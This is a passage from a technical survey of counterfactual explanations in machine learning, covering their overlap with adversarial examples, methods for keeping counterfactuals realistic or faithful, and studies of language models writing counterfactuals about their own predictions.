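| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Wachter's method agrees with the attacks that follow the model's gradient, and C-CHVAE agrees with NAE, the attack that searches latent codes. An explanation method can thus resemble an attack more closely than it resembles another explanation method. The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and NAE is expected, because the researchers gave both the same generative network.

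None of these comparisons uses the true labels of the outputs, so they show that the algorithms search in similar ways but not that the resulting counterfactuals are misclassified. If the applicant at (−0.2, −1.4) would repay, DeepFool has failed as an attack and found a correctly classified counterfactual. The exact match also occurs in linear models, which have no unsupported regions, so a counterfactual can be identical to an attack's output and still pass the path test.

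Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether institutions trick their own models by issuing counterfactuals. The answer depends on what the recipient does. Someone who really earns more may also have become more likely to repay, but only adding pets to the form doesn't make a person more likely to repay.

### Realistic images that exploit local quirks

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search for counterfactuals only among realistic images, because standard gradient searches tend to produce adversarial examples. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that realism is not enough, because a classifier's output can also vary erratically from one realistic image to the next.

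In a hypothetical series of realistic portraits, the hair darkens from 0 (blond) to 1 (dark). A classifier's score for "blond" falls steadily from 1 to −1, so the prediction should change at 0.5, where the score reaches 0. But between 0.10 and 0.12 the score dips 1 point below this trend, to about −0.2. A search for the smallest change that flips the prediction therefore stops at 0.10, with a realistic picture of someone who is still plainly blond. Averaging the score over a window of 0.1 reduces the dip to 0.2 points and leaves the score there at about 0.6, so the search continues to 0.5.

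Bender and colleagues' method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), does this averaging indirectly. It trains a second network to imitate the classifier on perturbed and blended images, which smooths out local dips. The search follows the second network's gradients, uses a generative model to stay among realistic images, and stops when the original classifier changes its prediction. SCE also keeps each change sparse and prevents later counterfactuals from repeating earlier ones.

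To check the results, the researchers trained a new imitation of the classifier from different starting weights and counted how many of the changed predictions carried over. They compared SCE with DiME, FastDiME and an image method called ACE, which is different from the tabular ACE mentioned earlier. All of them restrict the search to realistic images.

| Task and classifier | ACE (images) | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
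|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair, ResNet | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling with added tag, ResNet | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Smiling with added tag, vision transformer | 54.6% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 63.9% |
| Artificial squares, ResNet | 100.0% | 28.4% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| Tissue samples, ResNet | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

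The tag is an artificial copyright mark that the researchers added to correlate with smiling. On the blond-hair task, nearly half of FastDiME's successful counterfactuals worked only on the original network. ACE's perfect score on the squares means little, because it changed the prediction for only 3.4% of the images it tried.

The test favours SCE, which searches with one imitation of the classifier and is then tested on another. The test also doesn't prove that every failed transfer came from a realistic image, since a generative model can let unrealistic details through. Removing individual parts of SCE would help to settle this, but in the key comparison, without smoothing, SCE changed the prediction for only 2% of the squares, too few to judge. Without the generative model, the share of successful transfers fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, so realism clearly helps even if it is not enough.

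Bender and colleagues also ran a test that does not rely on imitations. They had a simulated user with perfect knowledge label the counterfactuals, then retrained the classifier on them. For the ResNet that had learned to rely on the tag, retraining on SCE's counterfactuals removed 69.6% of the errors, compared with 37.8% for ACE and less than 10% for the other two. Smoothing may not account for the whole difference, because SCE's counterfactuals were also more varied.

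### Adversarial examples pass the path test

At the end of their paper on unjustified counterfactuals, Laugel and colleagues say that ongoing experiments suggest adversarial examples satisfy their definition of justification. The altered digits in Laugel's thesis also suggest this, since they passed a straight-line version of the justification test.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) had already found independent evidence in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, where they searched for paths between two images along which a network's prediction never changes. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint back into the class by the smallest possible change and repeats the process on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs of real images, 1,000 pairs of a real and an adversarial image, and 1,000 pairs of a real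 image and altered random noise. The algorithm found a path every time.

Newer networks seem to behave similarly. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined sets of four images with the same predicted class into loops and tried to fill each loop with a surface that stays in the class. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops across six networks, checking the surfaces at sampled points. Because the loops started from ordinary images, the results support the idea that classes are connected but don't test adversarial examples directly.

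If each class forms one connected region, a single correctly classified training image of a golf ball justifies every input that the network classifies as a golf ball, including the altered revolver. The path test would then reject nothing. It remains useful for tree-based models on tabular data, where unsupported regions are common, but passing it gives almost no information about a counterfactual for an image network.

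The paths may also cross parts of the space with no data. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes that networks form uncertain "bridges" between separate groups of training images, and that adversarial examples lie on these bridges. As indirect evidence, it reports that removing training images that classifiers consistently misclassified made a network more resistant to attack.

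How hard it is to find a path may be more informative than whether one exists. Vrabel and colleagues measured the highest loss on the straight line between two images, where a high loss means that the network gives the target class a low probability. The highest loss averaged 2.27 (a probability of about 10%) for 5,000 pairs of real images and 5.82 (about 0.3%) for 5,000 pairs of a real and an adversarial image. On a standard set of small images, a detector that used the losses along such lines and the network's output scores was 93.7% accurate for Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 69.8% for a simpler attack. The experiments did not include counterfactual explanations.

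### A true report of a flawed model

A counterfactual that looks like an attack, like an unjustified one, may still describe the model accurately and help developers find its faults. Freiesleben gives the example of a postal service whose network classifies a 0 surrounded by random dots as a 5. The service could use such images to improve the network before someone exploits the error.

The flaw may even be part of how the model works. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) found in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that image networks are most vulnerable to changes in the same directions they use to classify images. Removing every such change from an explanation could therefore remove part of what the network relies on. *ATEX-CF* (2026) deliberately uses attacks to choose which links to add to a graph of connected records when it builds counterfactuals.

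Bender and colleagues agree that a poor image that shows what the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not. They object to changes that misrepresent the classifier's general behaviour, which the transfer test can help a developer identify. A change that also works on a fresh imitation of the classifier probably reflects something general, such as reliance on the copyright tag. A change that works only on the original more likely depends on a quirk of its particular weights. An attacker could exploit that quirk, but it is little evidence of how the classifier treats other photographs.

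Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the model, not the explanation method, should be held accountable for implausible counterfactuals. They warn that a search can return plausible counterfactuals even when the model is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. In the pets example, a bank that allowed only salary to change would give the applicant sensible advice, but its developers could not tell from that advice that pets affect the decision.

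## Methods that keep counterfactuals realistic, and their costs

A bank can make its counterfactuals more realistic by reusing values from real applicants, or by training a second model on those applicants and using it to guide the search. Either way, the counterfactual is usually farther from the query, and for some queries the search finds nothing. A less visible drawback of using a second model is that the explanation then depends on more than the model that made the decision.

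### Reusing the differences between real cases

Few queries have a good native counterfactual of their own, but they can borrow from those that do. Keane and Smyth collect the pairs of real cases that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features. Their method then explains a new query in three steps:

1. It finds the pair whose member from the query's class most resembles the query.
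2. It copies the query and changes only the features in which that pair differs, taking the new values from the pair's other member.
3. It submits the result to the model. If the prediction has not changed, it tries values for the same features from other real cases of the target class.

For example, two of the blood-alcohol cases differ only in drinking time, which is 1 hour in one and 1.5 hours in the other. They can serve as a template for a guest who weighs 78 kg and has also drunk 6 units in an hour. The method changes his drinking time to 1.5 hours and runs the model again. If the model still predicts that he is over the limit, the method uses a longer time from someone who was under it.

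Smyth and Keane extended the method to use many nearby pairs instead of one. On each of ten test datasets, more than 80% of queries received a counterfactual with at most two changes when enough pairs were used. Average coverage was almost twice that of the original method. The counterfactuals were about three times closer to their queries than those of the simplest version, measured relative to the distance between the two members of the template pair. Finding the closest counterfactual usually took more pairs than finding any counterfactual at all.

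Because every value comes from a real case, the method cannot produce a value like 2.32 bedrooms. It can still combine real values in new ways, for instance by copying a thirty-year credit history into a 25-year-old's application. Smyth and Keane considered tests for unusual combinations irrelevant to counterfactuals built from real values, and used closeness to the query as a proxy for plausibility. Their results therefore show that the method explains more queries with smaller changes, but not that the resulting cases look like real ones. A method based on the same idea did well on the local outlier factor in a benchmark by Furman and colleagues, which is better evidence that such cases look real.

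### Following a path through dense data

Even a real case can be poor advice if no realistic series of steps leads to it. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary, which may be hard unless he first improves his skills. Their method looks for a real case that the query can reach through other real cases:

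1. It treats every training case as a node in a graph and connects two cases if they lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and the change between them is allowed. A rule might, for example, forbid any step that lowers someone's age.
2. It gives each connection a weight that grows with its length and with the scarcity of data around its midpoint.
3. It keeps as candidates the cases that the model assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in sufficiently dense data.
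4. It finds the candidate with the lowest total weight from the query, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to compute shortest routes.

In the experiments, the weight of a connection was

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated density. Suppose one approved applicant is 3 units away across a gap, with a density of 0.01 at the midpoint. Another is 4.5 units away, but three short steps lead there, each with a density of 0.4 at its midpoint. The direct route costs 3 × 4.6 = 13.8 and the longer one 4.5 × 0.92 = 4.1, so the method returns the applicant who is farther away. The formula needs densities below 1, because a higher density makes the weight negative and Dijkstra's algorithm cannot handle negative weights. A developer may therefore have to rescale the data first.

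Users often have to tune the method before it returns a useful counterfactual. On artificial data with two features, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser ones produced a good one, and still looser ones produced a bad one. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears, which leaves the user to judge whether the settings have become too loose.

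Some people may get no counterfactual under any reasonable setting. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distance limit and the forbidden changes split the graph into components, and that a person can reach only counterfactuals in their own component. If a few pensioners form their own component and none of them is approved, none will get a counterfactual, however many salaried applicants the bank approves. *FACEGroup* uses these components to check whether a model makes approval harder to reach for some groups than for others. Its printed formula multiplies distance by density, which would make routes through dense data count as longer, so the density term presumably needs to be inverted as in *FACE*.

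Building the graph also takes a lot of computation and memory, because the method must compare every pair of cases. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that one widely used implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, and therefore tests it on only a fraction of the data. For the 48,842 people in the Adult census data, a full table of distances at 8 bytes each would take about 19 gigabytes. Sampling reduces the memory needed, but it widens the gaps between cases and removes possible counterfactuals.

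Later methods avoid the single large graph. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) starts from a known counterfactual and builds a small graph between it and the query, adding points in the right direction and in dense regions of the data. It can require a minimum density at every point of a step or only on average, but an average can hide a short gap in the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) adds up the improbability of every small segment along a continuous path, whereas *FACE* checks only the midpoint of each step.

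### Searching the codes of a generative model

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, do not require the counterfactual to be a real case. Their method, REVISE, trains a variational autoencoder on the same records as the classifier. Instead of searching for feature values, REVISE searches for a code $z$, which the network's decoder $G$ turns into a realistic input:

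$$\min_{z} \; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, c\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ penalizes a prediction that differs from the target $y'$, and $c$ is the distance from the query. The search begins at the query's code and changes it in small steps that reduce the total. After each step, it decodes the new code and classifies the result, stopping when the prediction changes. The objective is nearly that of Wachter and colleagues, but a single change to the code can alter income, spending and savings together, as they vary in the training data.

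The decoder learns such relations only approximately. In an example from the paper, REVISE's counterfactual for a client at risk of defaulting on a credit card has a maximum bill of 1,549 over the last six months and a most recent bill of 2,060. This is impossible because those six months include the most recent bill. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction. The rival method in the same table, designed for linear models, also produces an impossible result, raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 while leaving the maximum payment over six months at 110. But it changes only two features, while REVISE changes all seven numerical features listed.

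REVISE also sometimes fails to find a counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues cite a study in which it failed on 22% of handwritten-digit images. They add that its results may look unlike the query, because the decoder produces the whole image, not just the altered parts. *Clarity* (2022) found REVISE's images generally better and less noisy than those from methods that alter pixels directly, although some were still unrealistic.

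Another option is to search over the features themselves and use the codes only as a guide. Delaney and colleagues tested such a method, which they call VLK, with the objective

$$c\,L_{\text{pred}} + \beta L_1 + L_2 + L_{\text{AE}} + L_{\text{proto}}$$

The first term rewards the desired prediction, the next two keep the change small and sparse, and $L_{\text{AE}}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The last term is the distance to a class prototype, which is the average encoding of the five nearest training cases in the target class. Using only the nearest five pulls the counterfactual towards a local group instead of the average of the whole class. But if those five include both pensioners and salaried workers, their average may resemble neither.

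These searches start over for every query. *FCx*, from 2026, instead trains an autoencoder to output the counterfactual directly, so most of the computation happens once, during training. It infers links between features from the data and discourages features without a direct link from varying together, which may make the counterfactuals less realistic. For example, if age increases experience and experience increases salary, then age and salary vary together without a direct link.

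### Density guidance and feature dependencies in 2026

Tan and colleagues also shift the work to training. Their generator, DensityFlow, learns a velocity $v$ for every point in the input space. To explain a query, it starts from the query's position and follows these velocities for a fixed time $T$, and the endpoint $x'$ is the counterfactual. In simplified notation, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{cost}} \int_0^T \lVert v(z(t), t) \rVert^2\, dt \;+\; \lambda_{\text{den}} \max\big(0,\; \log \tau - S(x')\big)$$

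The integral penalizes long routes. $S$ is the density score that Tan and colleagues learn by separating real cases from noise, and the last term applies if the score falls below the threshold $\log\tau$. Checking density along the whole route would be slow, so they check only the endpoint and report that this is enough in practice.

They counted how often seven classifiers assigned the counterfactual to the desired class, which is stricter than requiring one model's prediction to change. The table compares DensityFlow with a version without the density term and with whichever of four competing methods had the highest validity.

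| Dataset | Validity, DensityFlow | Validity without density term | Validity, best competitor | Distance, DensityFlow | Distance, same competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 90% | 82% | 75% | 1.60 | 2.61 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 73% | 64% | 61% | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 76% | 72% | 77% | 1.81 | 1.64 |
| Blood (donors) | 66% | 50% | 51% | 1.53 | 1.55 |

The density term raised validity on all four datasets, but results without it varied so much between runs on Adult and HELOC that the gains there are uncertain. Part of the lead on Adult may come from the test, because the best competitor there, BetaRCE, is designed for mild changes to one model, not for seven different kinds of classifier. The comparison also measures only validity and distance, so it does not establish that the counterfactuals are more plausible.

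A separate test shows that density guidance can increase the distance to a counterfactual. When Tan and colleagues used too few noise samples to mark where the data end, the generator took shortcuts through sparse regions. On COMPAS, the average distance fell to about 0.75, but validity fell as well.

Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, control how features depend on each other instead of how dense the data are. Their method, DANCE, uses a graph that predicts each feature from its "parents", the features that influence it. Experts can supply the graph, or the method can learn it from data. In its linear form, the plausibility penalty is the average squared gap between each feature and its prediction:

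$$L_{\text{plaus}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( x'_i - \sum_{p \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} w_{p \to i}\, x'_p \Big)^2$$

In their wine data, for example, wines with more residual sugar tend to have less alcohol, so a counterfactual that raises the sugar without changing the alcohol gets a higher penalty.

In a comparison of eight methods on 140 datasets, DANCE ranked significantly best on plausibility, sparsity and the model's confidence in the desired class. Its counterfactuals were significantly less varied than those from Wachter's method and DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals at once. A loss of variety is to be expected, because closely linked features leave fewer ways to change a case.

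The plausibility ranking is weaker evidence, because Bobek and colleagues measured plausibility with the same penalty that DANCE minimizes. The printed formula also sets the predicted value of features without parents to zero, so the penalty grows as they move away from zero, even when their values are consistent with everything else.

### When a sensible counterfactual hides the classifier

The main objection to these methods is that they can make a bad classifier look good. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that the methods rely on a generative model, rather than the classifier, to learn what realistic data look like. The explanation may therefore seem sensible even if the classifier has not learned this.

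In one experiment, three methods altered an image of a handwritten 9 so that a simple digit-recognition network would classify it as a 7. Wachter's method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that minimizes the classifier's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so all three are valid, and validity cannot show which of them best represents what the network has learned.

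In the loan example, suppose an autoencoder reduces each applicant to one number, the average of income and spending, and decodes it by setting both features to that average. Starting from the refused applicant at (−1, −1), a search over these codes can reach only points where income and spending are equal, and it stops at (1, 1). This counterfactual raises spending from −1 to 1, even though the bank's model counts spending against applicants.

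If the bank instead used a model that ignored spending and approved anyone with an income of at least 1, the search would again stop at (1, 1). It would also stop there for a model that ignored income and approved anyone who spent at least 1. An auditor who saw only these plausible counterfactuals could not tell the three models apart. The nearest flips would be less realistic but would reveal the difference, because they lie at (−0.2, −1.4) for the original model, (1, −1) for the income-only model and (−1, 1) for the spending-only model.

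(1, 1) is still a correct answer. An applicant who wants to know what kind of ordinary customer the bank would approve may find it more useful than any of the nearest flips, but it is a poor guide for a developer who wants to know what the model responds to.

### Taking the constraint from the classifier

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and their co-authors propose putting faithfulness first. They call a counterfactual faithful if it looks like a draw from $p_\theta(x \mid y')$, the distribution that the classifier with weights $\theta$ has learned for the target class, and plausible if it looks like a draw from that class's real distribution, $p(x \mid y')$.

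A classifier does not normally output such a distribution, so their method, ECCCo, derives one from the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. With two classes, scores of 5 and 1 give the first class a probability of 98%, and so do scores of 25 and 21. ECCCo also uses the level of the score. It defines the energy $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y')$ as the negative of the target class's raw score and treats inputs with low energy as typical of that class from the classifier's point of view. The search minimizes

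$$L_{\text{clf}}(x') + \lambda_1\, \text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

The first two terms again cover the prediction and the distance from the query. The last term uses conformal prediction, which checks the classifier against held-out cases to find which classes it cannot reasonably rule out for an input. $\Omega$ penalizes inputs for which several classes remain possible, without using an autoencoder.

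To measure faithfulness, the researchers generated inputs from the classifier. They started from random values and moved towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these generated inputs, and its implausibility is its average distance from real cases of the target class. The table gives results for California housing data. The joint energy models are networks trained both to classify inputs and to generate realistic ones. ECCCo+ is a variant that searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

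| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, joint energy models | Implausibility, joint energy models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals are even less plausible than Wachter's. According to the researchers, this result is correct because the networks have not learned what real houses look like, a failure that REVISE hides. With the joint energy models, the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness largely disappears. REVISE becomes as faithful as ECCCo, and ECCCo+ becomes almost as plausible as REVISE.

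The differences in faithfulness are modest, however. For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's score is 7% lower than REVISE's. On handwritten digits, ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE 0.248 for a simple network, and both scored 0.248 for a more advanced one. The measure also favours ECCCo, because the inputs used to judge it are generated from the same energy that it minimizes.

It is also debatable whether an ordinary classifier has learned a distribution at all, because training only requires it to separate the classes. In the linear loan model from earlier, the raw score for approval keeps rising with income, so an applicant on £5 million would count as more typical of approved customers than one on £50,000. Altmeyer and colleagues report a related problem in practice, that ECCCo can overshoot when minimising energy unless other terms constrain it. The faithfulness score also requires gradients,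 so they could not apply it to decision trees, the components of random forests, which are among the models with the most unsupported regions.

### Training the model instead

If faithful counterfactuals are implausible because the classifier has learned the wrong things, a developer can try to change the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues proposed this in January 2026 under the name counterfactual training. Each round of training adds three steps to the usual ones:

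1. It takes some of the training cases, picks another class for each at random, and searches for counterfactuals against the model as it currently stands.
2. It pairs each finished counterfactual with a real case of the target class. It then adjusts the weights to raise the target class's raw score for the real case and lower it for the counterfactual.
3. It takes early stages of the same searches, in which no feature has changed much, and trains the model to keep their original class. These serve as adversarial examples at almost no extra cost.

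The second step adds the following term to the training objective, where $x^+$ is the real case:

$$\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+, y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x', y^+)$$

As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two parts increasingly cancel out, and the term has less effect on the model.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training, using ECCCo's energy penalty to generate the counterfactuals. They measured implausibility by the average distance to real cases of the target class and by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases and is zero if the two distributions are identical. An asterisk marks changes statistically significant at the 1% level, and a negative reduction is an increase.

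| Dataset | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in MMD | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (artificial) | 58.9%* | 93.8%* | 51% | 100% |
| Separate clusters (artificial) | 26.3%* | 51.3%* | 100% | 100% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | 19.6%* | 8.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters (artificial) | −1.9% | −27.7% | 98% | 86% |
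| California housing | 10.7%* | 63.1%* | 100% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7%* | 24.8%* | 100% | 94% |
| Credit card default | 10.1%* | 50.4%* | 100% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.4%* | −70.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Adult (census) | 0.2% | 34.4%* | 99% | 68% |

Measured by average distance, the mean reduction is 26% on the artificial datasets but under 8% on the real ones. This measure is not ideal for the circles, where the improvement is largest, because the empty centre of a ring is closer on average to the ring's members than they are to each other. A point in the centre would therefore score better than a real case. However, the large drop in MMD suggests that the improvement on the circles is real. On Adult, the two measures disagree. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the dataset's many categorical features prevented the search from producing enough finished counterfactuals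 during training.

Counterfactual training seriously reduces validity on some datasets. The search failed for about a third of the Adult cases and more than a quarter of the credit card cases. The plausibility results cover only valid counterfactuals, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the people whose predictions are hardest to explain. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more counterfactuals, and that training is supposed to remove solutions that are easy to reach but implausible.

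Accuracy on ordinary test data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially. The repeated searches make training slower, although using the method only in the second half of training also brought improvements. Simpler methods may sometimes be enough, since on Give Me Some Credit and the credit card data the full procedure did not improve plausibility more than its parts did alone. One of those parts is a form of standard adversarial training.

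When REVISE generated the counterfactuals during training, plausibility usually improved less than with other generators and was more likely to get worse. This supports the objection to REVISE. Its counterfactuals depend heavily on the autoencoder, so they give the classifier less information about its mistakes.

Counterfactual training cannot help a bank explain decisions it has already made. Retraining produces a different model, and a plausible counterfactual for the new model may not be valid for the one the bank used when it refused the applicant.

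## Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can classify a case described in words and then explain the result by rewriting the case. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a clinician who uses a model to assess a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. The model predicts a high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would need to be different for the prediction to change, and the model's answer is that it would have predicted a low risk at a pressure of 110. This is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation because the model that made the prediction also wrote the altered input.

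A search algorithm tests its candidates on the classifier, but a language model can write its reply without classifying a patient with a pressure of 110. The reply is then an untested prediction of how the model would classify that patient, and it may be wrong. However, the model was trained on a lot of text about real patients, which might keep it from writing the absurd combinations of values that a numerical search can return.

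To check such a reply, someone has to give the altered case to the model in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) shows why. In one of its examples, a model correctly works out that a parcel of sweets weighs 16 pounds and is then asked to revise the problem so that the answer becomes 25. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model itself answers 26. With the simplest prompt, none of the seven models reached the target answer on more than 13% of its revised maths problems in a new conversation. When the earlier exchange stayed visible, the figure ranged from 17% to 86%, presumably because the models then had access to the target answer.

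### Measuring the overshoot

Mayne and colleagues also wanted to know how far a written counterfactual lies from the nearest input that would have changed the prediction. Nobody can list every possible rewording of a text, so they used three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features:

- **Income:** age and education, with 1,920 combinations. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
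- **House prices:** floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with 1,600 combinations. The threshold is $1.5 million.
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with 1,936 combinations.

The researchers put each combination into a sentence template and had seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, classify every sentence. The answers form a complete map of each model's decision boundary. The researchers then asked each model to revise every case so that the model's own answer would change, and looked up each revised case on that model's map.

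Their measure of overshoot is the excess distance. If $x'$ is the model's counterfactual and $x^*$ is the nearest case with the other prediction, it is

$$ED = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

where $d$ is again the Gower distance, the average change as a share of each feature's range. Suppose a model values a house of 2,000 square feet with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors at less than $1.5 million, and would change its answer at 4,000 square feet. That flip is at a distance of 0.05. If the model instead returns the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.67 and the excess is 0.62.

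Each model answered under two prompts. Under one, it only had to give a revision that would change the answer. Under the other, it had to give the smallest such revision and was given an explanation of the distance measure. The table shows the results averaged over the seven models.

| Dataset | Validity, any revision | Validity, smallest revision | Excess distance, any revision | Excess distance, smallest revision |
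|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Without a limit on the size of the change, the models usually succeeded, but by changing the input far more than necessary. When o3 had to move a house into the higher price class, it returned the largest house possible in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most revisions stopped short of the boundary. The excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they cover only valid revisions, and a small edit is most likely to be valid when the query is already close to the boundary. No model found the smallest change that crosses the boundary in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

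### Why the small edits fail

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models failed because their predictions were too unstable to have a clear boundary. They reworded the income question in 50 ways and put every version to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the revisions that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. Instability is therefore unlikely to explain the failures for this model and dataset, the only ones tested.

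Difficulty with the distance measure explains at most some of the failures. When Mayne and colleagues asked the models to pick the nearest of four houses, o3 was right every time, the two DeepSeek reasoning models at least 98% of the time, and the other four models 58% to 72% of the time. Yet only 32% to 50% of o3's smallest revisions were valid. The trade-off also persisted under three other distance measures. The paper labels the results for those measures as house data, but the Gower figures beside them are identical to the same model's income results.

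They suspect that the models do not predict their own behaviour. Thirty written reasoning traces from one DeepSeek model contained general remarks about what makes houses expensive but no attempt to work out how the model itself would classify the revised house. A six-step prompt that told the model to make such predictions raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions were wrong.

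All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better. Among these seven, though, models with greater general ability were not clearly more successful.

### What extreme corners reveal about plausibility

The study measured validity and minimality, not plausibility. The tendency towards extreme corners is only indirect evidence that the counterfactuals are implausible, because a four-storey house of 10,000 square feet is unusual but could exist, and nobody compared it with real sales. On the income data, overshooting could even produce ordinary values. Llama 3.3 70B often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree to reach the higher income class. As in the two-feature loan example, a counterfactual can need a large excess distance to be realistic.

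The nearest input that flips the prediction may be implausible. Datasets with every combination of feature values include 17-year-olds with doctorates and 500-square-foot houses with five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A language model would get a worse score if it instead chose a realistic case slightly farther away.

Corners still make poor explanations. On the heart data, o3 returned the highest or lowest corner in 34% of cases. The lowest corner is a 30-year-old with a blood pressure of 110 and a cholesterol level of 150. A 60-year-old patient learns almost nothing from hearing that the model would not diagnose heart disease in such a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, points out that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit.

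### Whether the edits touch what people consider relevant

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) examined which words a model changes to write a counterfactual. It appeared in September 2026, a year after the study of decision boundaries, but the ten models it tested are no newer than that study's. They come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The two tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another.

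In both datasets, human annotators had marked the words that justify the correct answer. Kalyvas and colleagues define evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP) as the share of a model's edits that fall on marked words:

$$ESMP = \frac{\text{edits on marked words}}{\text{all edits}}$$

If annotators marked "dull" and "predictable" in a review, and a model changes those two words and two unmarked ones, the score is 50%. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, with scores averaged over three prompts.

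| Task and family | Predictions changed, smallest | Predictions changed, largest | ESMP, smallest | ESMP, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama 3 | 4.2% | 89.3% | 33.4% | 50.0% |
| Reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% | 87.3% | 29.8% | 58.5% |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 3 | 19.8% | 88.5% | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% | 93.6% | 34.1% | 49.8% |

With each doubling in size, the share of predictions changed rose by about 12 percentage points. These prompts also asked for minimal edits, so the high success rates seem to contradict the results on houses and incomes. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" moves a review far across the boundary, while a minimal change to a house has to land just beyond a threshold that the model has no access to. Kalyvas and colleagues measured closeness by how much of the original text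 survived, not by the distance to the nearest flip, so their counterfactuals may overshoot too.

ESMP is a closer measure of plausibility than excess distance, but it scores only the location of an edit, not the resulting text. A model could replace a marked word with nonsense and still score well. It could also score badly for an accurate explanation if its prediction depended on an actor's name that no annotator had marked. Even for the largest models, 40% to 50% of the edits fell outside the marked words.

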